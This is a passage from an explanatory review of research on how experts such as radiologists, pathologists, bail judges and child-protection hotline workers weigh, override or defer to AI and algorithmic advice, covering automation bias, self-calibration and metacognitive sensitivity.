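In 79 readings, a radiologist kept a diagnosis of cancer although the AI had found none. Sixteen of these diagnoses were cancers that the AI had missed, and the other 63 were false alarms. Keeping these diagnoses was worthwhile if missing a cancer is at least four times as bad as a false alarm, which many doctors would probably accept.

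In another 65 readings, a radiologist kept a diagnosis of no cancer although the AI had flagged a cancer. The radiologists were right in 48 of these and missed a cancer in 17. This much better record fits the finding that experts can examine a marked spot and recognise it as harmless. But rejecting the AI's advice did more good than harm only if missing a cancer is less than about three times as bad as a false alarm.

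No single weighting of missed cancers against false alarms makes both kinds of override worthwhile. If a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the extra cancer diagnoses were worthwhile but the dismissed warnings were not. If the two errors are equally bad, the reverse is true. Caution can therefore excuse only some of the radiologists' overrides.

These totals come from eight people who examined the same 75 patients, so a few unusual scans could have affected them a lot.

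### Feedback made little difference

The radiologists might have overridden the AI less if they had known it was more accurate than they were. At least 30 days later, Chen and colleagues showed each radiologist their own accuracy in the first study, the AI's accuracy, and their accuracy with the AI's help. The radiologists had to answer a question about these figures before they could diagnose the next 100 patients, this time seeing the AI's answer from the start.

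The radiologists were right for 69.6% of these patients, while the AI was right for 76.0%. Fifty of the patients had also appeared in the first study, which allows a fairer comparison. The feedback did not significantly improve the radiologists' accuracy with the AI on those 50 patients, which was 65.7% in the first study and 64.7% in the second, compared with 70.0% for the AI alone.

It doesn't seem to have improved their opinion of the AI either. The radiologists rated its accuracy at an average of 2.4 out of 5 after the first study and 2.1 after the second. Some of their complaints were specific, for example that the AI did poorly in the transition zone, a region of the prostate. Calibrated distrust requires this kind of knowledge, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't provide.

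The second study changed both the feedback and when radiologists saw the AI's answer, so it can't isolate the effect of either. With only eight radiologists, it could also have missed a modest benefit.

Combining the radiologists' decisions worked better. In the first study, a majority vote of the eight radiologists was right for 73.3% of the patients when they had the AI's help and 68.0% when they did not, while the AI alone was right for 69.3%. Individual radiologists had not, on average, achieved this complementary performance. One likely reason is that radiologists wrongly override the AI on different patients, so the others can outvote them, while most of them override it when there is a clear sign that it is mistaken.

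However, the vote was right for only three more patients than the AI. Chen and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but they ran their tests on samples of 400 drawn from only 75 patients, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. In the second study, the vote was right for 75 of 100 patients and the AI for 76. Few hospitals could also ask eight radiologists to read every scan.

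### Can the same radiologists trust an AI too much and too little?

The same radiologist can reject right advice on one case and accept wrong advice on another, so these results are consistent with the experiments in which wrong AI advice misled radiologists, including very experienced ones. In the prostate study, radiologists rejected right advice in 80 readings, and in 8 others they abandoned a correct diagnosis because of wrong advice. In 3 of those 8, they had found a cancer and then accepted the AI's all-clear.

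Radiologists could make both errors while giving the AI the same weight. In the earlier example, a radiologist who started at 10% moved only to 29% when the AI's prediction was 90%. Another radiologist who finds an X-ray harder to judge might start at 40%. With the same weights and AI prediction, they would end up at 66% and decide that the condition is present. The first radiologist has under-relied on the AI if it is right, and the second has over-relied on it if it is wrong. Radiologists who show automation neglect can therefore still be misled, especially on the difficult or ambiguous scans where wrong advice does the most damage.

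How researchers design an experiment also affects which error they find. In the prostate study, radiologists had to give a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, and people may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have just given. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists could see the AI's suggestion while they were still deciding.

Hospital records suggest that reliance can also change over time. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists at an American hospital system that introduced an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. Across 117,063 scans, the radiologists agreed with the AI 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it flagged one. High agreement on negative results is unsurprising if most patients had no clot.

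The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer two explanations. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right and stopped rejecting good advice, or they may have become used to deferring to it and stopped catching its mistakes. The rejection rate would fall in either case, so to tell the two apart, researchers would need to know how many of the flags that radiologists stopped rejecting were real clots.

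## Which experts distrust well?

Experts who know how likely they are to be wrong should make the best use of an AI, and an experiment with lay people supports this. Among radiologists, years of practice and skill at the task did not reliably predict who gained from AI.

"Expertise" can mean at least four things here: years of practice, accuracy without help, experience of working with AI, or good self-calibration, which means that a person's confidence matches how often they are right. A radiologist with 20 years' practice may never have used an AI, and one who reads scans very well may still be too sure of every reading.

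### Experience and skill did not predict which radiologists gained

Researchers looked for traits that predict who benefits from AI, using 140 radiologists' estimates for 15 findings in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. With AI, average error fell by an estimated 0.47 points on a 100-point scale for the half of radiologists who did best with it, and rose by 0.36 points for the other half.

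The researchers tried to predict which half a radiologist belonged to using three traits: having more than six years' experience (the median), specialising in chest imaging, and having used AI tools before. None of these traits made a significant difference overall, alone or together. When the researchers used all three, the radiologists they expected to gain more gained 0.07 points, and those they expected to gain less gained 0.09.

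Radiologists' accuracy without the AI did not reliably predict how much they gained from it either. The more accurate radiologists mostly stayed more accurate than the others once everyone had the AI's help.

Luck can distort this result, as it may have done for the most skilled mammogram readers who used CAD. Radiologists who scored badly by chance without the AI will probably seem to improve with it even if it doesn't help them. Weaker radiologists appeared to gain much more than stronger ones when the researchers measured skill and gain on the same patients, but the link between skill and gain was no longer significant when they measured skill on one set of patients and gain on another.

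These findings are compatible with the experiments in which experience protected radiologists from wrong advice. Most of those experiments compared trainees or students with qualified staff, whereas everyone here was a practising radiologist. The gain from an AI also depends on how a radiologist responds to both right and wrong advice, so one who resists all advice more strongly will avoid some harm but lose some benefit. Finally, the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect of experience.

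The radiologists as a group did not reliably recognise the AI's bad predictions. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the right answer, seeing it reduced their error by 0.7 points on average. In the very rare cases where it was off by more than 80 points, seeing it increased their error by 17 points.

### Why a mistake about yourself matters as much as a mistake about the AI

Suppose a scan either shows cancer or doesn't, and a radiologist and an AI disagree about it. One of them must be wrong, so the radiologist has to compare two chances of error. If their errors are unrelated, the comparison is simple:

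odds that the radiologist is right = radiologist's usual odds of being right ÷ AI's usual odds of being right

Suppose a radiologist reads a certain kind of scan correctly 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) and the AI reads it correctly 90% of the time (9 to 1). When they disagree, the odds that the radiologist is right are 4 to 9, or a 31% chance, so the radiologist should follow the AI.

Now suppose the radiologist wrongly believes that they get 95% of these scans right (19 to 1). When they disagree with the AI, they will put the odds that they are right at 19 to 9, or a 68% chance, and override it. They know exactly how accurate the AI is, but they act just like someone who judges their own accuracy correctly and thinks the AI is right only 65% of the time.

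Underconfidence causes the opposite error. A radiologist who is right 95% of the time but believes the figure is 80% will defer to the AI when they should overrule it. In both cases, more information about the AI's accuracy would not help, because the radiologist has misjudged their own accuracy.

### Guessing ages with an AI

Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, tested whether self-calibration affects how much people gain from an AI. They recruited 732 people online and showed each participant 160 photographs of faces. Half of the people pictured were over 21. Participants estimated the probability that each person was over 21 and could win a bonus for accurate estimates.

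The researchers randomly assigned 493 participants to see an AI's estimate for half of the photographs, while the other 239 never saw one. They told the first group that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best, and that its probabilities were calibrated, so that when it was 80% confident, for example, it was right about 80% of the time.

Caplin and colleagues measured each person's ability and self-calibration on the photographs shown without AI estimates. Ability was the share of photographs a person classified correctly, and self-calibration was how close their average confidence came to that share. Someone who was 80% confident on average but right 65% of the time would be overconfident by 15 percentage points. About four in five participants were overconfident when working alone.

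On the remaining photographs, people without the AI were right about 65% of the time, and the AI's help raised this by 6.9 percentage points. The table uses the published estimates to show how this gain differed between people one standard deviation above and below average on each measure.

| | Good self-calibration | Poor self-calibration |
|---|---|---|
| **Low ability** | 9.7 points | 7.0 points |
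| **High ability** | 5.4 points | 2.7 points |

People who knew their ability was low gained the most, and people with high ability who misjudged it gained the least. As the odds calculation predicts, more confident people did relatively worse on photographs where the AI was right, and less confident people did relatively worse where it was wrong.

The researchers could not assign people to be well calibrated, so some other trait might explain the difference. But self-calibration did not predict accuracy among people who never saw the AI, which suggests that it was not just another sign of ability. The result also held when the researchers accounted for scores on a reasoning test.

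Low-ability participants also tended to be the worst at judging their own accuracy, so many of the people who most needed the AI used it poorly. Without the AI, the gap in accuracy between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles was 5.8 points. The AI narrowed it to 3.9, and Caplin and colleagues estimate that it would have been 2.3 if everyone had judged themselves perfectly.

This experiment does not show that people who know their limits are good at spotting an AI's errors. The AI was about as accurate as the top 6% of people working alone, so most participants could have done well by copying it every time. Even with its help, 68% did worse than the AI alone. Someone who knows they are bad at guessing ages can gain a lot by nearly always deferring to the AI, without knowing which of its estimates are wrong.

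### Knowing how often you are wrong and knowing when

To spot an AI's errors, an expert needs to know which of their own answers to doubt. *Metacognitive sensitivity* (Lee, Pruitt and colleagues, 2025) draws on research into metacognition, or people's judgments about their own thinking, to separate two properties of confidence. Metacognitive bias is being overconfident or underconfident on average. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones.

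Two hypothetical radiologists each read 900 scans and get 80% right. The first is 80% confident about every scan. The second is 95% confident about 600 of them and 50% confident about the other 300, and is right at those rates. Both have an average confidence of 80%, which matches their accuracy, so neither has metacognitive bias. Only the second has metacognitive sensitivity, meaning higher confidence on the scans they are more likely to get right.

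Suppose both radiologists now get an AI that is right on 90% of each group of scans and whose errors are unrelated to theirs. The first should always follow the AI, which gives 810 right answers, the same as the AI alone. The second should trust their own reading on the 600 scans they feel sure about and follow the AI on the rest, which gives 840. Knowing their average accuracy is enough for the first radiologist to match the AI, but the second can beat it because they also know when they are likely to be wrong.

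Caplin and colleagues compared average confidence with average accuracy, so their measure mostly captures bias. In signal detection terms, correcting a bias improves the threshold for overriding the AI, while sensitivity contributes to discernment.

Lee and colleagues cite experiments on pairs of people to argue that metacognitive sensitivity matters. In one series, by Bahrami and colleagues, two people judged which of two displays contained a pattern with higher contrast, and discussed their answers when they disagreed. Working together helped when the two were about equally good at seeing the difference and hurt when one was much better. The results fitted a model in which partners told each other how confident they were. Pescetelli and colleagues later found that pairs with higher average metacognitive sensitivity gained more from working together.

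Lee and colleagues, who focus mainly on the AI, argue that AI systems should report how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They present no new data, and people's confidence in a visual task is very different from their confidence in a diagnosis. But the argument also applies to experts, because comparing their confidence with the AI's helps only if both tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

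### Overconfident people follow less advice

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, directly studied people who overrate themselves. They recruited 314 people online to answer difficult multiple-choice logic questions, and analysed the answers of the 249 who passed every attention check. Participants answered each question alone, saw an AI's advice, and answered again. After six questions, four of which the AI got right, they estimated how many of their final answers were correct.

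| | Underestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overestimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Final answers that were right** | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| **Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing** | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| **Accepted right advice after a wrong first answer** | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| **Kept a right first answer against wrong advice** | 67% | 41% | 27% |

The people who overestimated their scores switched to the AI's answer least often, as we would expect. But when the AI was wrong, they kept their right answers no more often than the other groups did, although their overconfidence should have helped them do so. The people who underestimated their scores did best, better than those who estimated them accurately.

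Luck probably explains part of this pattern. He and colleagues compared people's estimates with their scores on the same six questions. If everyone had guessed four right, those who happened to get two right would have counted as overestimating, and those who happened to get five right as underestimating. The overestimating group would then have had lower scores, even though its members were no more confident than anyone else.

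Some participants then completed a tutorial and answered six more questions. Accuracy fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underestimated themselves and rose from 46% to 51% among those who had overestimated themselves. He et al. suggest that the tutorial may have made the first group feel superior to the AI. But the scores could also have moved this way if the first group had been lucky on the earlier questions and the second unlucky, and both then returned to their usual level.

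The difference in how often people switched to the AI's answer lasted better. People who had underestimated themselves switched in 47% of disagreements before the tutorial and 48% after it, while those who had overestimated themselves switched in 31% before and 36% after. So the experiment gives fair evidence that overconfident people follow less advice, but weak evidence that they are worse at telling good advice from bad. Caplin and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring self-calibration on one set of photographs and the gain from AI on another.

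### What physicians said while they decided

Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues, in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, asked 68 novice physicians and 12 experienced radiologists to think aloud while they used an AI. The novices were medical students or in their first year of clinical work, and the radiologists averaged about nine years' experience. Each participant used CT scans to decide whether three patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease. They had no AI advice for the first patient, right advice for one of the other two, and wrong advice for the other. The researchers had told them the AI was right 90% of the time.

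For the two patients with AI advice, participants also saw a table of lung measurements. The scan and the measurements always pointed to the right diagnosis, so anyone who checked the advice against them could find the error.

Some physicians settled a disagreement with the AI without checking anything. One novice had correctly concluded that a patient had COPD, then saw the AI's contrary advice and wondered aloud how accurate the tool was and how accurate she was. She chose the AI's answer without looking at the scan again. Others declared the AI wrong. They were all comparing general impressions of themselves and the AI, which can't show who is right about a particular patient.

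Other physicians went back to the evidence but examined only one side. Some retraced their own reasoning and ignored whatever supported the AI. Others looked for evidence to justify the AI's answer. One novice who had noticed signs of COPD decided that the patient must have emphysema instead, a milder-sounding diagnosis that let him agree with the AI. Some invented reasons for the AI to be wrong, such as a badly rendered image, when the image was fine. These physicians were among the most confident and satisfied, so confidence is poor evidence that a physician has caught an AI's error.

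The physicians who usually reached the right diagnosis checked both their own reasoning and the AI's against the scan and measurements. Jussupow and colleagues call these checks self-monitoring and system-monitoring. This fits the argument that a person must compare their own chance of error with the AI's, and it shows how a physician can estimate both for a single case.

Experience did not guarantee this kind of checking. The table compares the radiologists with the 47 novices in the main experiment.

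| | No AI | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Novices without clinical experience** | 81% | 87% | 46% |
| **Novices with up to a year of it** | 71% | 95% | 65% |
| **Experienced radiologists** | 83% | 83% | 67% |

The radiologists did a little better than the novices when the AI was wrong, but correct advice did not make the radiologists more accurate. These rates imply that if the AI had been right 90% of the time, as the researchers had claimed, radiologists would have been right about 82% of the time with it and 83% without it. Jussupow and colleagues estimate that novices would have improved from 77% without the AI to 87% with it.

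The study had only 12 radiologists, so one changed diagnosis moves a figure by eight percentage points. None of the differences between radiologists and novices was significant. Jussupow and colleagues report that radiologists ignored the AI more often than novices did, but eight of the 12 radiologists saw its advice only after they had examined the other evidence. Novices also ignored the AI more often when they saw its advice last, so the order may explain some of the radiologists' resistance.

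### Quiz players who knew what they didn't know

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, recorded how 23 experienced quiz players worked with AI teammates in two tournaments. In one part of the game, a team of up to three people answered a question, then saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AIs, and gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82% of the time. Always picking the better of the two AI answers would have given the right answer 78% of the time, so the teams achieved complementary performance, meaning that people and AIs together did better than either alone.

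The players made few mistakes about when to use the AIs. They abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where they could have, and missed a right AI answer in 3.9%. One likely reason is that their confidence was a good guide to whether they were right (high metacognitive sensitivity). The teams were confident about 632 of 666 right first answers but only 178 of 998 wrong ones, counting questions they couldn't answer as wrong. When their first answer was wrong, they missed the AI's right answer 17% of the time if they had been confident and 1% if they had been unsure.

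A quiz player who can't recall a name knows it, but few experts get such a clear sign that they don't know something. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour, for example, may have no reason to feel unsure.

The evidence on skill is mixed. In an appendix, highly skilled players' trust was better calibrated than weaker players', with a calibration gap of 8% compared with 22%. But in the main analysis, a team's skill at answering questions did not predict its skill at using AI. Some strong teams rejected too much correct advice and some weak teams accepted too much wrong advice, while teams in the middle balanced the two errors best. None of these patterns is firm, because there were only nine teams.

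In another part of the game, the AIs could answer for the team unless the players muted them. Muting improved the scores of eight of the nine teams. The ninth, a strong team, muted its AIs too readily and lost points the AIs would have won, as we would expect from blanket distrust.

The players did improve with practice. When the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% by the end. Each round had a different theme, so differences in the questions may explain some of this change. But the players had also watched particular AIs succeed and fail, and their choices of AI teammates broadly matched how well those AIs performed. Familiarity with a particular AI may be more useful than general experience with AI tools, which did not predict how much the radiologists gained.

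### Do experts discount algorithms because they are experts?

Logg and colleagues (2019), cited by He and colleagues, found that experts may discount an algorithm's advice more than lay people do. One interpretation is that experts resist algorithms because they see themselves as experts, regardless of the case. If so, better self-calibration might do little to change their decisions.

But some discounting is reasonable. An expert who is right 95% of the time should give the same AI's advice less weight than a novice who is right 60% of the time. To show that experts discount advice too much, researchers must compare the weight they give it with the weight it deserves.

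Several results are evidence against the idea that experts are generally averse to algorithms. The qualified radiographers whom Rainey and colleagues tested gained slightly more from correct advice than students did, and the advanced residents whom Dusunceli Atman and colleagues tested trusted good estimates more than early residents did. The quiz players adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time when they had no answer or were unsure of their own.

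Confidence is a more plausible explanation. In an experiment described by He and colleagues, people who considered themselves very familiar with a task trusted an AI assistant more than others did but relied on it less. They may have thought they didn't need it. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues may also have neglected the AI partly because they were too confident in their own readings. Their neglect looked much milder once the researchers corrected for errors in the radiologists' own probability estimates. A direct test would measure whether experts give the AI's advice less weight than novices who are equally accurate and equally confident about the same cases.

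## Do the same patterns appear outside radiology?

The same patterns largely appear outside radiology. Expert birdwatchers resisted an AI's wrong answers better than beginners did, but they also accepted fewer of its right ones. Most bail judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than the algorithm would have. Staff at a child-abuse hotline did best, often making sensible decisions when faulty software showed them the wrong risk score.

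### Numerals and mushrooms

Spotting an AI's error takes at least some knowledge of the subject, because without it a person has nothing to compare the AI's answer with. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) reports that people had great difficulty catching a program's mistakes when it read numerals in Kannada, a southern Indian script they didn't know. They tended to accept the wrong readings, and quickly. Seeing similar examples helped them judge the program's right readings but not its wrong ones.

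It is less clear that people who know a fair amount do better than people who know a little. In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior* (Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues, 2023), 410 people went on a virtual mushroom hunt, where they had to pick the edible mushrooms and leave the poisonous ones. For each photograph, an app showed the species that an AI rated most likely, how likely each one was, and whether it was edible. The AI was real, and some of its predictions were wrong.

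The participants had first taken a test of mushroom knowledge, which the researchers wrote with the help of mycologists (scientists who study fungi). Those who scored higher did not make detectably better decisions with the app. Knowing more about AI made no detectable difference either.

This is weak evidence about experts, because the study may have included few of them. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, the team's own account, explains that the study was aimed at the general public and that the researchers could not expect any prior knowledge of mushrooms. "Knowledgeable" participants were those who did well on the test compared with other members of the public. The photographs also left out smell and texture, which an experienced collector would use. The main result did not separate right advice from wrong advice.

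### Birdwatchers with an AI that was wrong half the time

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) made a better comparison in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* because they sought out people who knew the subject. They recruited 136 people, partly through birdwatching and conservation groups, and used a short identification test to divide them into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%.

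Each participant named the bird species in 12 photographs, then saw an AI's answer with an explanation and answered again. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was wrong about six of them. Some participants got explanations in words, such as a description of the bird's belly and head. Others saw the three photographs the AI found most similar. Half of the explanations did not fit the species the AI had named.

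| | Right answers alone | Right answers with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-experts, explanations in words** | 6% | 46% |
| **Non-experts, similar photographs** | 8% | 43% |
| **Experts, explanations in words** | 48% | 57% |
| **Experts, similar photographs** | 46% | 55% |

The AI alone was right 50% of the time, so only the experts achieved complementary performance. The non-experts gained far more from the AI, but they would have done slightly better by copying it every time.

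Experts were much more likely than non-experts to keep a right answer when the AI contradicted it, but less likely to adopt the AI's right answer when their own was wrong. So some of their resistance to bad advice came from a general preference for their own judgment. But their accuracy with the AI implies that they reached the right answer despite an AI error more often than they reached a wrong answer despite correct AI advice, by 11 to 14 percentage points, a difference that blanket distrust could not have produced.

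This may not be enough in practice. The AI was normally right on 86% of photographs of these kinds of birds, or about six right answers for every wrong one. At that accuracy, the same experts would have beaten the AI only if they rejected no more than about 2% or 3% of its right answers. They probably rejected more, since they were less willing than the non-experts to accept right advice.

The similar photographs presented with the AI's answer could help experts notice an error. When the AI was wrong, experts who had started with the right answer kept it 29% of the time if all three photographs showed the species the AI had named, and 57% of the time if the photographs did not match the AI's answer. In most of the cases without a match, the photographs showed the correct species. For example, the AI identified a Tennessee Warbler as an Orange-crowned Warbler but presented three photographs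 of Tennessee Warblers, so an expert could see that something had gone wrong.

Mismatched photographs were an imperfect warning because they also appeared beside right answers. When they did, experts accepted the right answer 16 percentage points less often, although that difference could be due to chance. Three photographs of the same wrong species also misled people who had already identified the bird correctly. Warblers can look very alike, so the photographs may have seemed to confirm the AI's answer.

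### Pathologists who estimated tumour cells

The pattern is similar in other areas of medicine. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 people who work in pathology, the study of diseased tissue. Twenty-five were qualified pathologists, and more than half of the 28 had over 15 years' experience. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, which helps a laboratory judge whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI's estimates.

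The researchers trained the AI themselves, and all of its errors were real. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made large mistakes on the rest. On average, its help reduced the pathologists' error from about 14 percentage points to 12.

Rosbach and colleagues counted clear mistakes by checking whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. In 67 of 560 readings with the AI, participants switched to the AI's side of this threshold, correcting an error in 29 and abandoning a right answer in 38. So the AI improved the average estimate but led to slightly more new errors than corrections at the threshold. This can happen because a small change, such as from 24% to 26%, can cross the threshold, while a larger one, such as from 80% to 60%, may not.

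Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 spoiled readings as a 7% rate of automation bias, and cite an earlier review that found rates of 6% to 11% with older medical software. These figures are shares of all readings, including those where the AI was right, so they do not measure how often doctors accept wrong advice. The 7% may also include errors that the AI did not cause. Pathologists often disagree about the percentages they estimate, and one who sees the same image two weeks later may cross the 25% line without any advice. A second group who read the images twice without the AI would have shown how often that happens.

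The pathologists did seem to distinguish between good and bad advice. Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the pathologist's first estimate and the AI's. When the AI's estimate was closer to the truth, it had a weight of 0.74 and the pathologist's had 0.26. When the AI's estimate was further from the truth, it had a weight of 0.30 and the pathologist's had 0.64.

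Some of this difference would appear even if the pathologists had ignored the AI. First estimates that were badly off by chance would tend to be closer to the truth the second time, and so closer to a good AI estimate. The figures therefore overstate how well the pathologists recognised good advice. They are better evidence that bad advice still influenced them somewhat.

More experienced participants relied less on the AI. Reliance averaged 0.51 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), and it fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience. The difference between people with less than five years' experience and people with more than 15 was therefore 0.18. Participants who had been more confident in their own estimates also relied on the AI a little less.

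But Rosbach and colleagues measured this across all the AI's advice, so we can't tell from the result whether experience made participants better at spotting bad advice or more distrustful of all of it. The researchers acknowledge that experience could lead people to underuse accurate advice. Only two participants had less than five years' experience, so the comparison with beginners is also weak.

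Participants had only ten seconds for half of the images. Under this time pressure, their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54. They abandoned right answers for wrong ones 19 times in each condition, but the wrong answers were off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19 points otherwise. Nineteen cases per condition are too few to conclude much from this difference, though it makes sense that people who have no time to check an estimate would move closer to it.

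### Judging overrides when some outcomes never happen

Courts and public agencies keep records of overrides in real cases. The difficulty is to work out which of them were right.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 decisions by 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between 2016 and 2020. A bail judge decides whether an arrested person can go free until the case is over. The law in this city directed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or another arrest.

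An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of a new arrest using facts such as age, criminal record and the type of charge. It recommended detaining the 16% with the highest risk and releasing everyone else. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

These overrides are hard to evaluate, partly because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date. If a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether the judge was right, which makes this kind of mistake hard for judges to learn from.

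Counting the outcomes that did occur would also be misleading. The published figures imply that roughly 30% of the defendants whom judges released against the algorithm's advice later committed misconduct, so about 70% of these overrides look right in hindsight. But these defendants were about twice as likely to commit misconduct as those whom both the algorithm and the judge wanted to release. A judge who was more lenient than the algorithm could make many such "right" overrides without predicting misconduct well.

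Angelova and colleagues dealt with both problems by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

1. They took the share of defendants that a judge released and supposed that the algorithm had released the same share, starting with the lowest risk scores. The judge and the algorithm would then differ in whom they released but not in how many.
2. They estimated how often the defendants chosen by the algorithm would have committed misconduct, including the ones whom real judges had detained. Cases on a given shift went to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone in the algorithm's group, while others released fewer. The researchers fitted a line to the judges' release and misconduct rates and extended it to the point where a judge would release the whole group.
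3. They subtracted this estimate from the misconduct rate among the defendants whom the judge had actually released.

For example, for a judge who released a little over 80% of defendants, the algorithm's misconduct rate would have been 13.8%. If 17% of the people that judge released committed misconduct, the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate.

The method depends on extending the line correctly. This is fairly safe here because many judges already released most low-scoring defendants, so the line did not have to go far. A more cautious version gave similar results. It extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else.

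### Most judges made the algorithm's decisions worse

An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm at the same release rate, and 10% did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, although that figure is less certain.

If the judges had released everybody, about 14.7% of defendants would have committed misconduct. Among the people they did release, the rate was 15.9%. So the defendants they jailed were, if anything, less risky than those they released.

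Ten percent of 62 judges is about six people, but the margin of error runs from almost none to about a fifth of the judges. The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the good ones with certainty. Still, the differences in skill were probably real, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after correction for chance variation.

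Goals other than low misconduct, such as preventing violence, do not seem to explain why the judges looked unskilled. The results hardly changed when Angelova and colleagues counted only violent offences, or when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. Judges who predicted misconduct better also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally, so the less accurate judges were not sacrificing accuracy for fairness.

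The algorithm was a simple points system. A more sophisticated algorithm that the researchers built from the same facts would have beaten an estimated 95% of judges.

### What the better judges seem to have known

The judges had information that the algorithm did not use. They usually decided before the hearing, from a report that listed the algorithm's inputs alongside other details, such as whether the defendant was homeless and exactly what had happened. An officer could add notes, such as that the defendant had threatened a witness or showed signs of mental illness. These reports gave the researchers an unusually good view of what the judges knew beyond the algorithm's inputs.

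The researchers divided the judges into those who probably did worse than the algorithm and those who were more likely to have matched or beaten it. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and gave similar weight to the facts it used, such as age and criminal record.

For each group, the researchers built a model that predicted the judges' decisions from those shared facts alone. The two models' decisions would have led to nearly the same misconduct rates. The better judges did better than their model and the worse judges did worse than theirs, so the gap between the groups came mainly from what the judges added beyond the shared facts.

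The worse judges were less willing than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of risk. They were more willing to release people whose reports contained warnings from an officer, which did predict misconduct. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and the worse judges gave more to demographic factors such as race.

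The better and worse judges also reacted differently after a case in which someone already on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Such a case is weak evidence about the next defendant, and usually a different judge had released the person. But over the next four shifts, the worse judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate did not clearly change. The worse judges had become more suspicious of defendants in general, but misconduct among the people they released did not detectably fall.

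The better judges more often released people on conditions such as drug treatment or supervision, while the worse judges more often required money bail. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, some judges may have better results because of the conditions they set, which would still be useful, and not because they can tell who is likely to misbehave.

As with radiologists, years of experience did not predict who did well, and neither did a law degree or a past career as a prosecutor. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group, but this may be chance, because it was the only statistically significant result among several career and personal traits.

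Public pressure also seems to have done little to improve judges' choice of when to follow an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before facing re-election, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct changed little.

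Angelova and colleagues cite similar results from other fields. In one study, managers who often overrode hiring recommendations ended up with worse employees. In another, when doctors departed from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, most of those decisions had no measurable justification. But a third study found that doctors and their close relatives followed guidelines on medicines less than other patients did, perhaps because they knew something the guidelines left out.

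### A hotline with faulty risk scores

Child-protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, answer calls from people who suspect child abuse or neglect. They decide whether to "screen in" each call, which means sending someone to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that calculates a risk score from 1 to 20 using public records, including a family's past contact with child services, the courts and welfare programmes. Workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate the highest-risk cases.

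The county later discovered that the tool had sometimes failed to retrieve information and had treated the missing information as zero. Some families therefore got the wrong score, although most scores were right or nearly right. It would be unethical to give workers false scores deliberately, but *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this accident to see what they did when the score was wrong.

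The researchers recalculated the score the tool should have shown and compared it with the one the worker saw. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of the families whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others.

When the tool showed a low score for families who should have been in the highest-risk group, workers were about as likely to screen them in as when it showed the right score.

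Workers did less well with scores that were too high. When a family's displayed score was in the low or middle range but should have been even lower, they screened the family in for an investigation about as often as families whose scores were right. They noticed more errors at the top of the scale. They screened in 66% of all the cases that the tool marked as needing a supervisor's approval to dismiss, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake. The difference is real but modest, since more than half of the mistaken warnings still led to an investigation.

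De-Arteaga and colleagues also looked at the outcomes of investigations, because a recalculated score is only another prediction. After an investigation, a social worker decides whether the family needs services. Among investigated families with displayed scores between 11 and 15, more than half of those whose score had been too low were found to need services, compared with 15% of the others. The workers had been right to be more worried about the families whose scores were too low.

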